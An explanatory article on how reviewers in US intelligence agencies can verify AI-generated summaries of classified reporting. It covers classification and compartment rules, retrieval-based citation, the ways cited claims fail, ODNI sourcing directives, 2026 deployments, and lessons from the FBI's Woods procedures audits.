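# Checking AI-written intelligence summaries when reviewers cannot see the classified sources

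## Secrecy rules, networks and the models now running on them

An intelligence summary condenses what an agency has collected on a question for readers who lack the time, and often the permission, to go through the material themselves. Analysts have always written these summaries, but large language models, which generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, have begun to draft some of them. Commercial language models now run on the US military's classified networks.

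*AI and expertise*, an article that a counterintelligence analyst wrote under the pen name Martin for the CIA's in-house journal, describes intelligence work as delegation. A policymaker cannot sit in on another government's deliberations, so an agency recruits someone who can and then interprets what that person reports. Somebody has to approve the resulting summary before it goes out. The approver could at least question a human author who had read the reports, but when a model writes the draft, perhaps nobody has read them all. The analyst who prompted the model saw its answer and perhaps opened a few links to the sources, and the approver may not be allowed to open any. How much the approver can still check depends first on access rules that are much older than the software.

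### Who may see what

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, is the basis of the American classification system. It sets three levels according to the harm that officials could reasonably expect from disclosure: damage to national security for confidential, serious damage for secret, and exceptionally grave damage for top secret. A clearance is the government's finding, after a background investigation, that a person can be trusted with information up to one of those levels. To see classified information, the holder must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need-to-know, meaning an official reason to see the particular item. An analyst with a top secret clearance who covers Latin American banking is not entitled to see a top secret report about Russian submarines.

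Compartments add a further restriction. They are closed sets of especially sensitive information that only individually admitted people may see. Agencies use them when a report's content would point to its source, such as a tapped cable or an official who is one of four people in a room. A security officer admits each person through a read-in, a briefing on what the compartment protects followed by a signature. Admission to one compartment gives no access to others. Some compartments have classified names, so outsiders may not know to ask for access.

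Originator control, marked ORCON on documents, lets the agency that produced a report limit who receives it. A recipient agency can use the report inside its own headquarters or include it in another product that goes only to the report's original recipients. It needs the producing agency's consent to share the report's contents with anyone else. A summary that draws on an ORCON report inherits the restriction.

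The levels also run on separate networks. In the Defense Department, SIPRNet carries material up to secret. JWICS, the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, carries top secret and compartmented material, and its terminals are in specially secured rooms. Staff move files between the two through controlled transfer points, and a file needs a review before it moves down to SIPRNet. The Pentagon grades cloud environments by "Impact Level". Level 5 is for sensitive but unclassified information, and Level 6 goes up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls Level 7 "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems".

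### From a source's words to an assessment

In an invented example, a CIA officer meets a source who works for a foreign port authority. The source says a colleague told him that eight missile launchers arrived on Tuesday night, but he did not see them himself. The officer sends headquarters a write-up of what the source said, the circumstances of the meeting, and the officer's view of the man's mood and motives. This write-up is raw reporting, and normally only the field station and the few headquarters staff who handle the source can read it. For an intercept, the raw form would be the recording, and for a satellite pass, the image data.

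An officer at headquarters then removes whatever might identify the source and issues a numbered report, called a serialized report, to a list of authorized readers. It includes a source descriptor, which briefly states what affects the source's quality, for instance that he has indirect access and has reported reliably for three years. The readers, who may number a dozen or hundreds, need the right clearance, access to any compartment the report falls under, and a place on the distribution list.

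Finally, an analyst uses the report, an intercept and some imagery to write a finished assessment that the country has probably moved a missile battalion to the port. US sourcing rules call for an endnote for each source the judgment depends on. The assessment goes to policymakers and commanders, many of whom could not open the report cited in the endnote. Even those who could would find an agency's account of what the man said, while his own words and the officer's impression of him stay in the raw reporting.

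### How a model cites, and how its claims fail

A model's training data do not contain last night's reporting, so a tool that answers questions about it has to fetch documents first. The usual method is retrieval. Ahead of time, software splits every document into passages and computes a long list of numbers for each, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a user asks a question, the software computes a list for it in the same way and picks the passages with the closest lists, perhaps twenty. It commonly measures closeness by the cosine of the angle between two lists, treated as directions in space. The software then gives the model the question and the passages, each with a label such as its report number, and instructs it to answer from the passages and cite the label after each claim. The display turns the labels in the answer into links.

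The model generates a citation by the same process as the sentence before it, and nothing in that process guarantees that the sentence follows from the cited passage. Software can reject citations that do not match a retrieved document and restrict the search to documents the user may see, but neither step checks the sentence's claim.

A cited claim can go wrong in four ways, and they demand different things of whoever wants to catch them.

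An AI-written summary may cite a report number that no agency ever issued. A reviewer could catch this with a catalogue of report numbers, without reading the reports. But compartments undermine even this check, because if a number is missing from the catalogue, the reviewer cannot tell whether the report was fabricated or is one he is not allowed to know exists.

A cited report can also be real but not support the claim. For example, it may cover the right port and week, but according to the report officials only expected launchers, while according to the summary the launchers arrived. To catch this kind of error, the reviewer has to read the passage itself.

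A lost caveat is harder to spot. The summary line "Eight launchers arrived on Tuesday" matches the report on number, object and day but omits that the source heard this from a colleague. A reviewer who checks only the matching line will pass it. To notice the omission, the reviewer needs the whole serialized report with its source descriptor, and if the headquarters officer had already cut the hearsay, only the raw reporting would reveal it.

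A summary can also leave out contrary reporting. Suppose a satellite image from Wednesday shows an empty quay, and the summary doesn't mention it, though every citation is accurate. The image may have ranked twenty-first in a search that returned twenty passages, the user may have lacked permission to see it, or the model may have received it and left it out. A reviewer can find this failure only by looking beyond the cited documents to the holdings the tool selected from.

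### Three obstacles

Reviewers may be unable to open a source for several reasons, which are easily confused but have different remedies. A reviewer may lack permission because his clearance is too low, nobody has read him in to the compartment, or he has no need-to-know. An official with the authority could grant that permission.

Another reviewer has every permission she needs but still cannot check the sources. Either the report is on JWICS and her desk has only a SIPRNet terminal, or the summary cites thirty reports and the briefing starts in fifteen minutes. More clearances would not help her, but a JWICS terminal, more time or a summary with fewer citations would.

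In other cases, nobody at the reviewer's end can see the original, or it no longer exists. A foreign service may share its conclusions but withhold the transcript. An agency may let no outside analyst read its source files, whatever compartments that analyst has access to. The CIA destroyed 92 videotapes of detainee interrogations, the Justice Department told a court in 2009, so anyone checking a claim about those sessions has to work from the written record.

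Much of the trouble arises when a summary passes between people with unequal access. For example, an analyst on JWICS who belongs to two compartments asks her tool what has come into a port this month. The tool searches with her permissions. The summary cites five reports, two of them compartmented, and takes on the strictest markings of any source it uses. Her reviewer has the same clearance but belongs to neither compartment. Before showing him the draft, she must cut the compartmented detail or make it vaguer, and he receives a text with three citations he can open and two he cannot. If he asked the tool the same question, it would search with his permissions, skip the two compartmented reports and produce a different summary. He could not tell whether the two versions differ because hers is wrong or because she can see more.

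A reviewer could also have the right to read every source but not the summary. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* relates a hypothetical from Garrett Lee, a sales executive who sells security products at the software company Broadcom. In it, a model with access to maintenance schedules, supply data and deployment plans works out which units will struggle over the next sixty days. That assessment appears in none of the documents and is more sensitive than any of them. Under Executive Order 13526, officials can already classify a compilation of unclassified items if the combination reveals something new.

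### What is deployed as of December 2026

The CIA's plans are known mainly from one speech. On April 9, 2026, Deputy Director Michael Ellis said that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects the year before and had, for the first time, used AI to generate an intelligence report, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. He also announced AI "coworkers" inside the agency's analytic software, which will draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards, the agency's rules for sound analysis. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) adds that Ellis expects them in all analytic platforms within two years. Semafor's headline claim that no human was involved in the report goes further than Defense One's wording, and neither article covers what the report was based on or who approved it. Comparing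 drafts with tradecraft standards could well catch a missing endnote or a judgment without a confidence level. To catch the omission of a source's caveat, the tool would also have to read the cited report, and the published accounts don't specify whether it will.

The agency's OSIRIS platform uses language models to summarize open-source material such as news and public data, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it*. A reviewer can usually look up that material, so these summaries are far easier to check than summaries of classified sources. John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, has made clear that the agency will not wait until such questions are settled. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*, quotes him as saying that a risk-free approach "doesn't exist".

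On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on its Level 6 and Level 7 networks. The War Department's official release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, lists the purposes as "data synthesis", situational understanding and decision support. Breaking Defense reported that some of the contracts were still unfinished that day, and the department did not say when the models would arrive.

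Claude, made by Anthropic, ran on classified networks inside Maven, a military data system built by Palantir, until Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over limits on its use. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Under Secretary Emil Michael as saying in September that about 90% of the workloads had moved to other suppliers, with Maven finished months earlier. The switch matters to reviewers because what users learned about how often one model dropped caveats does not carry over to its replacement, and a summary may not show which model wrote it.

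GenAI.mil, the platform that most military staff know, is a separate system. ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* reports that the platform has more than 1.7 million users and that its versions of ChatGPT and Grok have Level 5 approval, for unclassified material only. Staff may still carry habits between the two systems. One official with access to GenAI.mil told Vincent that he rejects any staff product that its author has not run through AI at least once.

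On June 5, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded the Biden administration's October 2024 memorandum, NSM-25, and its associated guidance. He ordered agencies to adopt commercial models quickly and from several suppliers, and left commanders and agency heads responsible for their lawful use. The order requires a governance policy for AI in national security systems and a classified annex within 90 days, by September 3. Standard methods for testing such systems are due within 120 days, by October 3, and will be published only "where appropriate". Agencies must also start joint exchanges of data and models by October 3 that are "accessible across multiple enclaves", which are closed parts of a network with their own security controls. If these exchanges work as described, they could help reviewers whose terminals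 cannot reach the sources, but not reviewers who lack permission to see them.

Opinions differ on how much this changed. Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz give separate assessments in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations. Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, stresses that testing moves from a civilian standards body into the security agencies. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change, above all in the principle that humans stay accountable. The privacy group EPIC disagrees, and points out in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSM-25 came with a framework of prohibited uses and minimum practices, while NSPM-11 came with none.

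EPIC has the stronger argument on AI-written analysis specifically. The NSM-25 framework barred agencies from issuing intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without a warning that identified it to readers. The text of NSPM-11 has no equivalent, though the governance policy or the annex could restore one. NSPM-11's testing provisions do not replace the warning, because a test can measure how often a tool errs on a set of trial questions, but a reviewer cannot use it to determine whether the sentence about the launchers in a particular summary is wrong.

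Later developments have been mostly administrative. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reported that in October the Pentagon launched a pilot that will use AI to manage classification. If software comes to influence how documents are marked, it will also influence who can check summaries of them. On October 27 Michael ordered a study of up to twelve months on bringing commercial AI and cloud services into classified networks. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*, it will cover security approvals, suppliers' access to data and the management of models. In November the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office as part of a government-wide change in terminology. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) notes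 that this change leaves the rules on responsible use as they were.

Labeling appears to be the most concrete practice any agency has publicly described. Breaking Defense reported that Vice Adm. Frank Whitworth, as director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery, said his agency frames every AI-generated product with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) and sends it out with "no human hands" involved. Readers can tell from the label how the product was made, but not whether anyone compared it with the image.

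Little else is public. The War Department release does not describe how anyone checks the models' output, and Federal News Network found it unclear how the department would use the tools. In these announcements, neither the Pentagon nor the CIA says whether its tools attach a source to each claim, whether they process raw reporting or only serialized reports, how often approvers open the sources a summary cites, or what error rates the agencies have measured. Some of this may be in the classified annex, which most readers of the summaries could not see either.

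## The view that every claim must be open to its reviewer

On the strictest view, reviewers should approve only sentences whose sources they can open. If a summary cites five reports and the reviewer can open only three, someone must either get the reviewer access to the other two or remove the claims that depend on them.

Two versions of the port report show why someone might hold this view. In one, the source watched eight launchers come off a ship. In the other, a colleague told him about them. A model that leaves out how the source knew will write "Eight launchers arrived on Tuesday" from either version and attach the same report number, title and date. The reviewer sees the same words in both cases, so any test he applies to them gives the same result, and in one case that result is wrong. He may know from experience that reports like this are usually hearsay, but that makes him equally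 suspicious in both cases. He also cannot tell whether the model misread the report or left out a later line in which the source admits that he had been drinking. Only the original differs between the two cases, so somebody has to read it.

That argument does not show that the reviewer himself must read the source, but two further points support this. First, a colleague's assurance that "the report supports this" is a very short summary of a document the reviewer has not seen, and it can fail in the same ways as the longer one. Second, the reviewer answers for the result. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence sets common rules for American intelligence agencies. Under its directive *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also known as ICD 505, staff remain accountable for analysis that draws on AI and must be able, when appropriate, to challenge and reject what it produces. A reviewer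 can hardly challenge a finding about a report he has never seen.

### What a citation must contain

Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, comes closest to the strict view among ODNI's directives. The current version dates from January 2015. The directive is meant to let readers judge the sources behind an assessment and, within the access rules, find and retrieve them.

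An analyst must add a source reference citation, a numbered endnote, when the text names a source directly, as in "according to a port official", or when a specific part of the analysis depends on a source. ODNI includes judgments, estimates, alternative hypotheses and confidence levels among these parts. If a reader who opens the source would not see at once why it is relevant, the analyst must explain why in the text. Background reading goes in a separate, optional list. An AI tool that cited all twenty retrieved passages for a paragraph that depends on two of them would break the rule, even if every passage concerned the port.

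Each endnote gives the agency that published the source, an identifier precise enough to retrieve it, a title, a date and any page number. It carries separate security markings for the endnote, the information the analyst took and the whole document. It also needs a source descriptor unless the main text already has one. In the port example, the endnote might name the CIA, a report number and 12 November, mark the passage secret and the document top secret, and describe a source with indirect access and a three-year record. A reviewer with only a secret clearance can tell from the last two markings that he may ask for the passage but not open the document.

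ODNI requires analysts to take an intelligence source's descriptor from the source document and to explain any substantial change. A simple safeguard for AI tools would be to have ordinary software copy the descriptor, so that the model never rewrites it. A reviewer could then notice, without opening the report, that an unqualified statement about launchers relies on a source described as having "indirect access". He would still miss a caveat that appears only in the body of the report.

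The endnote should also cite the most original source in a form suitable for analysis. For the launchers, that is the serialized report, rather than last week's assessment that mentioned it or an AI summary of both. This rule helps against circular reporting, in which several reports look independent but rest on one source, because two assessments that drew on the same port official would cite the same report. But the endnotes do not lead to the raw reporting, so a reviewer who follows every one will still not find a caveat that headquarters removed.

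ODNI strongly encourages a source summary statement that describes the strengths and weaknesses of the evidence as a whole, which sources matter most, and where they agree or conflict. A reader would expect this statement to mention Wednesday's image of the empty quay, but a model that missed the image would probably miss it again when writing the statement.

ICD 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), adds nine tradecraft standards for the analysis itself. A reviewer can check several of them from the draft alone. He can see whether the analyst used the approved terms for likelihood, in which "likely" means 55 to 80 percent, and whether any sentence wrongly combines likelihood with a confidence level. He can also follow the argument and see whether the analyst considered other explanations. But he needs the sources to check whether the analyst described their quality properly, separated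 reported information from conclusions, and acknowledged significant contrary information.

Language models write fluently and follow a prescribed vocabulary well, so an AI draft is likely to do best on the standards that a reviewer can check without seeing the sources. The failures that worry supporters of the strict view fall mostly under the other standards. Even so, neither ICD 203 nor ICD 206 requires reviewers to open any source before approving a product. The directives give reviewers a right to see the source trail, within limits, and leave each agency to decide whether reviewers follow it.

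### Where the rules give way

ICD 206 applies only to types of product that ODNI has listed in consultation with the agencies, and only to products that go outside the agency that made them. The directive therefore doesn't require endnotes in a summary that an analyst generates for her own branch chief. ODNI can also exempt a whole type of product if mission needs would consistently prevent compliance.

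Where sourcing and secrecy conflict, secrecy takes priority. An analyst may omit parts of an endnote, such as the title, if they would raise its classification above that of the main text. The endnote must still let someone on a suitably authorized system find the source. In a sanitized copy, which has had sensitive detail removed, ODNI lets analysts change the sourcing information and, if necessary, delete it. Sometimes only an unclassified identifying number remains. The people who review or read such a copy have the least access of anyone in the chain, and they also get the least help in finding out what the text is based on.

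In a crisis or during fast-moving military operations, an agency can issue an assessment without full sourcing and reissue it with sources as soon as feasible, within 30 days at most. By then a commander may have acted on the assessment of the launchers. An AI tool weakens the case for this exception because the software already has the report numbers when it generates the text and can attach them immediately, though checking the citations would still take as long as before.

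ICD 206 also contains a promise that comes close to the strict view's ideal. ODNI stated that "as soon as practicable" the agencies would adopt a way to give each reader customized access to cited material through Public Key Infrastructure, a system of digital certificates that identify users to computers. When a reader clicked on a citation, the system would open the report or refuse, depending on who the reader was. *Intelligence Community Directives*, the Federation of American Scientists' list of published rules, shows that some groundwork already existed. It includes guidance from November 2010 on granting access according to a user's attributes, such as clearance and role.

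Later rules restate the aim but don't establish whether the promised method ever came into general use. In ICD 121, issued in 2017, ODNI told agencies to make information "readily discoverable" and "appropriately retrievable" across their shared systems, with users limited to their approved mission need. This requires agencies to share information, but it isn't evidence that a reviewer can click on an endnote and open the source. Even a fully working version would save time for reviewers who already have permission but would not give access to those who lack the compartment.

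### Citing a model's output

ICD 206 predates analysts' use of language models, but Intelligence Community Standard 206-01, signed on December 2, 2024, includes ODNI's instructions for citing them. The standard covers publicly available information, commercially available information and the open-source intelligence that analysts derive from both. According to Federal News Network, it replaced a 2017 standard that was not public. A trainer of open-source analysts told the outlet that it also applies to all-source analysis, so it can govern the public and commercial material in a classified assessment, but not the rest.

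An analyst who uses a model on such material must document the tool in enough detail for a reader to judge its contribution. In a guide to the standard, Pangea Research explains that this means recording details such as the model version, prompt, training data and accuracy rate, since changing the prompt can change a model's results. *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, which Mason wrote for the software company Babel Street, reproduces the standard's own example. The example names an invented platform and quotes a prompt asking for a formal report on Beijing with citations from National Geographic.

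A reader of that endnote learns what the analyst asked for, but not whether National Geographic supports any sentence in the answer. He can look up the magazine to check. A reviewer of a classified summary often cannot look up the source, so the same endnote would leave him with only the platform and the prompt.

Pangea Research compares a model's training data to a human source's access, meaning what the source is in a position to know. The comparison suits a chatbot that answers from its training data, but not a retrieval tool on JWICS, whose answer depends on which reports the search returned for that user that day. A useful citation of such a tool would need to include the search terms, the user's permissions and the full list of retrieved reports, including those the model did not cite. With that record, a reviewer could tell whether the image of the empty quay reached the model or ranked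 twenty-first and was left out. But the record would also be sensitive, because it would list compartmented reports by number, and some reviewers could not open it either.

ICD 505 appears to be the nearest public rule for classified reporting. It calls for AI that, "when relevant", lets staff meet ICD 203 and ICD 206, and for data that remain traceable from input to output "to the maximum extent practicable". Its notice rule, which resembles the warning in the NSM-25 framework, requires agencies to tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless operations, security or the protection of sources prevents it. ODNI did not specify what the endnote to an AI-written sentence should contain.

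The directive's status is also uncertain. An April 2026 copy of ODNI's public list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, includes ICD 505 with a notice that all such policies are under review. The list shows only one standard under ICD 206, ICS 206-01. ODNI had written ICD 505 partly to advance NSM-25, which President Trump rescinded that June, so the text may change.

### Letting the reviewer in

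An agency that accepts the strict view has to give reviewers more access or give the model less. Giving reviewers more access is the older approach, and its simplest form is the read-in.

The CIA (1977) examined how well this worked in an internal study of its codeword compartments, which mostly protect intercepts and overhead photography. Of the 163 employees who answered its questionnaire, 73 percent said they had not been denied codeword information, but the respondents were not a random sample, and people cannot report being denied a document they have never heard of. Detailed interviews with those closest to the compartments revealed more problems. Two Navy compartments gave the CIA a fixed number of places, too few for the analysts who needed them. Managers responded by briefing people in and out in rotation, which the study described as compartmentation defeating its own purposes.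 An agency that tried to read in every reviewer of every AI summary would soon run into the same limit.

Even analysts admitted to a compartment did not always get the original text. The National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, sometimes gave CIA analysts gists and paraphrases when they wanted the full message. The CIA study attributed this partly to how the compartments had developed. Their managers recognized collectors, who run the system, and consumers, who read the finished product, but provided poorly for people whose needs fell in between. Reviewers are among those people. They need more than a policymaker does, because they have to compare the text with its source, but they don't need to know how a satellite works.

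A tearline is an easier way to widen access. A report's writer adds a version at a lower classification, traditionally below a line where a clerk could tear the page, and people without the higher clearance get that part. ODNI has had a directive on tearlines, ICD 209, since September 2012. The problem for a reviewer is what the writer leaves out. The CIA study cited an estimate that sanitizing removes a quarter to a third of the original information. Two experienced analysts admitted that under deadline they quickly cut anything that looked sensitive.

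Details about how a source knows something are especially likely to be cut, because they help identify the source. "A colleague on the quay told him," for example, reveals that he has a colleague there. A tearline could therefore confirm that eight launchers arrived but omit that the report was hearsay, which is what the reviewer was looking for. ICD 206 adds slightly to the problem by placing the endnotes before the tearline version, so a reader who receives only that version doesn't get them.

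After the September 11 attacks, Congress pushed for broader intelligence sharing, notably in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. ODNI's *Discovery and Dissemination or Retrieval of Information within the Intelligence Community* (2009), known as ICD 501, carries out part of that mandate. It separates discovery, or learning that a report exists, from obtaining its contents. Discovery alone lets a reviewer rule out an invented citation and learn which agency to ask for access.

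The right to discover has exceptions. In May 2009 ODNI issued guidance on exempting information from discovery, along with a process for settling disputes over sharing. When a report is exempted, the reviewer cannot tell its number from a fabricated one. ICD 505 extends the principle behind ICD 501, a "responsibility to provide", to the data that AI tools may use and to their output, but it keeps the exemptions.

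### Giving the model only what both can read

The alternative is to restrict what the model reads. Permission-filtered retrieval normally checks each document against one person's permissions. A tool could instead check it against both the author's and the reviewer's, and search only the documents that pass both. The reviewer could then open every citation in the draft, and nobody would need a new clearance.

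Suppose the author is allowed to open 40 reports on the port, the reviewer is allowed to open 25, and 22 reports are open to both. The tool searches only those 22. It leaves out the three that only the reviewer can open, though he may think of them himself. It also leaves out the 18 that only the author can open, which are 45 percent of her material.

Suppose the 22 include a satellite image of eight long vehicles on the quay, a shipping notice and the report from the port official. The model writes that eight launchers probably arrived on Tuesday. The reviewer opens all three sources, finds the sentence fair and approves it. But the missing 18 include an intercept in which an officer complains that his battalion has been sent wooden decoys. The summary is wrong even though it matches its sources, and the reviewer had no way to find out.

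If the eighteen reports were a random selection, they would include any single decisive report 45 percent of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because agencies put reports in compartments when the source is unusually well placed. But readers can overestimate compartmented reports. The CIA study found that some readers were so impressed by the trappings of codeword material that they considered it more accurate than other reporting. Plenty of compartmented reports are dull, and some are mistaken.

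The author could catch the error, since she is allowed to read the intercept, but she used the tool to avoid reading 40 reports. An agency could instead run the tool twice, once on the 22 reports for the draft and once on all 40 for the author alone. If the two versions agree, she sends the first. If they differ, she looks for the report that made the difference and asks for the reviewer to be admitted to that one, a much smaller request than admission to all 18. This depends on the second version reflecting the intercept, and the second run has to stay inside the compartment.

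Shared access also conflicts with ICD 203, under which analysis should draw on all relevant information available. But the directive lets analysts apply its standards in a way that suits the scope of their sources, so a summary could include a line such as "based only on reporting at the secret level". The reader would then at least know not to take the lack of any mention of decoys as evidence that there were none. Longer approval chains make the problem worse. If the branch chief can open only 15 of the 22 reports, the tool can use only those 15, and adding another approver can never increase that number.

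Filtering the search is also not enough if the model learned compartmented material in training. ODNI requires each agency to judge whether a model could reveal or recreate classified data it has been exposed to. If it could, its output takes the highest classification and strictest markings of all those data, unless classification guidance justifies different ones. So a reviewer could be barred from reading a summary written from 22 documents open to him, because the model was trained further on compartmented reports.

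### The danger to sources

Agencies restrict access to reports to protect their sources. If the port official is one of four people who could have known about the delivery, a leak may send him to prison or get him killed, and the agency would lose his future reporting. Giving every reviewer access puts more people in a position to expose him, in order to catch errors that may not exist. Many of the people who guard compartments would therefore reject the strict view outright.

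The strength of this objection depends on how many readers the agency adds. If, for illustration, each reader independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing a report in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is about 1.2 percent with twelve readers, 1.3 percent with thirteen, and 18 percent with two hundred. The objection is a strong reason not to send the report to everyone who might one day review something about ports, but a weak reason not to show it to one more cleared officer.

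The security objection to showing reviewers the sources is somewhat stronger when the same officer reviews summaries from ten compartments. A foreign service that recruited him would get all ten, which is the loss that compartments exist to prevent. Assigning a separate reviewer to each compartment would avoid this, but somebody still has to approve the assessment that combines material from all ten.

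Secrecy has also led to deaths. Before Pearl Harbor, a June 1941 agreement between Army and Navy intelligence named only nine recipients for intercepted communications, and the commanders in Hawaii did not regularly receive the decrypted Japanese messages. The CIA study blamed that failure in large part on the mishandling of compartmented intelligence. *Information Sharing*, a chapter of the WMD Commission's 2005 report to President Bush on American intelligence, called for commonly accepted principles of risk management, under which agencies would weigh the danger of sharing information against the danger of withholding it. It found that such principles were largely absent. Lord Butler's 2004 review of British intelligence on Iraq had also recommended that protecting sources should not keep technical reports from the best available experts.

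The strict view is most convincing when a decision would be hard to reverse and the judgment rests on one or two closed reports. Reading one reviewer in to one report is a small burden compared with striking a target because a summary dropped a caveat. The view is much less convincing for a daily summary with thirty citations, where many read-ins would be needed and most errors would do little harm. Read-ins also don't help when a foreign service won't share a transcript or a tape no longer exists. The strict rule would keep any claim based on such sources out of every summary, even if the claim were sound.

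## The view that a person with access can vouch for a claim

A reviewer may be unable to open the report on the port, but perhaps a dozen other people can. If one of them compares the summary's sentence with the report and signs a statement, called an attestation, that the report supports the sentence, the reviewer can rely on that attestation.

Vouching requires much less of a security officer than a read-in does. The agency gives no one new access to the source, so the port official faces the same danger whether one reviewer relies on the signature or two hundred do. The summary can also keep evidence that a search limited to shared permissions would discard, such as the intercept about wooden decoys. The signer has a reason to be careful, because her supervisor can ask how she understood the passage and discipline her if she never opened it.

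People vouched for claims this way long before language models. In every source descriptor, a headquarters officer gives their word about someone whom most readers will never meet. The accountability rule in ODNI's ICD 505 partly meets this need for model output, but it covers the whole product, whereas an attestation ties one person's name to one sentence and one source. For more than twenty years, the FBI has tried something similar to attestation in its requests for secret surveillance, and auditors have published the results.

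### How the FBI ties facts to documents

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) lets the FBI wiretap or search suspected foreign agents if a special court approves. The FBI must show probable cause, roughly a reasonable basis for believing that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The judges can question the government, but they rely on its sworn account of the facts, and no opposing lawyer is there to dispute it. A judge is therefore in much the same position as someone reviewing a summary without seeing its sources.

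In November 2000 the court raised concerns about errors in 75 applications from counterterrorism cases. Michael Woods, a lawyer in the FBI's Office of the General Counsel, drafted new rules, which became known as the Woods procedures. *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Procedures to Ensure Accuracy* (Woods, 2001) describes how a headquarters supervisor swore to the facts in each application but took them from the field office. Many of those facts lay "well outside the personal, or even programmatic, knowledge" of the supervisor. The Justice Department's lawyers, the attorney general and the court then relied on the supervisor.

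Under the new rules, headquarters sent each draft back to people who knew the facts. The case agent, who ran the investigation, corrected the draft, and he and his squad supervisor recorded their review on a verification form. If the draft described a criminal case in another field office, that office received the relevant pages and any context it needed, and its agent reviewed them. A prosecutor signed off on any account of a prosecution. The headquarters supervisor could not sign an application containing a fact he was unable to verify, so the fact had to come out or the application had to wait. In an emergency, an assistant director could waive a requirement but had to document the waiver in the case file.

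The 2001 form recorded who had reviewed which pages, but not which document supported which fact. According to the U.S. government's *Response to the Court's Order Dated December 17, 2019* (2020), the FBI first told case agents in 2006 to keep a separate file, which agents call the Woods file, with support for every factual assertion. From April 2006, before filing an application that used an informant, a government lawyer also had to verify that the FBI had checked its description of the informant with the official who handled him.

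By the period auditors later examined, the case agent signed a form affirming that every factual assertion in the application was accurate and supported by a document in the file. A supervisor signed that he had reviewed the file and found support for each assertion. If the application described an informant, his handling agent, a source coordinator or either one's immediate supervisor had to state that they had reviewed the description of his background and reliability and that it matched his file.

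The FBI also had arrangements for people who could not see a source. Some information is so restricted that the case agent may not put it in the Woods file, so headquarters staff with access confirm it instead. Justice Department lawyers check a sample of applications after the court has approved them, and for informants they normally work from redacted documents. If even those could identify the informant, the lawyer can submit a request form, and a source coordinator checks the informant's file and reports the result. A reviewer would need something close to this for the port official.

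### How the procedure performed

Michael E. Horowitz, the Justice Department's inspector general, opened a wider audit after finding serious errors in four applications against a single target, the first of them from 2016. He is not the former Pentagon official of the same name who assessed NSPM-11. *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (Horowitz, 2020) gave the first results. His auditors visited eight field offices, which had filed more than 700 applications against US persons between October 2014 and September 2019. They selected 29 and tried to compare each with its Woods file.

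The FBI could not find 4 of the 29 files, and for 3 of those it did not know whether a file had ever existed. The other 25 applications all contained facts that the file contradicted, did not clearly support or did not cover. The auditors counted an average of about 20 such issues per application, and about 65 in the worst one. About half of the applications used informants, and in many of those the file lacked the required statements from someone who knew the informant's record.

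Some agents also did not recheck old facts when they renewed an application, which the FBI must do every 90 days to continue surveillance. They told the auditors that they had verified those facts the first time. In one case, errors in the first application went into every renewal.

The auditors chose the sample by judgment instead of at random, so the figures are weak evidence of how common such failures were across the FBI. They also looked only in the Woods file, so a true statement counted as a failure if its supporting document was filed elsewhere.

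DOJ OIG's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021), from the same inspector general's office, separated these cases. By then the FBI and the Justice Department had searched their other records and reported 209 errors to the court, in 27 of the 29 applications. For another 209 facts, the Woods file lacked adequate support, but the FBI found support elsewhere. The auditors also found that the file had been missing or incomplete for at least 183 of the more than 7,000 applications the FBI had inventoried.

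The department judged 4 of the 209 errors to be material, meaning capable of influencing the court's decision on probable cause, but concluded that none had undermined that decision. In one of the four, the application stated that the target had expressed support for an organization but omitted evidence that the target had made the remarks to provoke law enforcement officers. The remarks were in the source, but leaving out the context changed their meaning. Another application lacked the required statement on an informant's reliability.

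Of the remaining 205 errors, 42 were wrong dates and 38 were typographical. In 93 cases the application differed from its source document in some other way, such as naming a country on the wrong continent. The field offices could find no documents to support another 17 statements. In 15 cases the application named the wrong source, such as a review of social media when the information had come from an informant.

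The FBI stressed how few errors were material. It said in a press statement that the first 14 applications contained about 2,651 factual assertions, of which it had flagged 64 and judged one material. In an August 2020 statement, the Justice Department mentioned only the two material errors known at that point. DOJ OIG thought such statements appeared to tolerate error, since 124 of the 201 non-material errors then known were more than typing mistakes or wrong dates. The FBI rejected this, replying that the court had ordered it to assess materiality.

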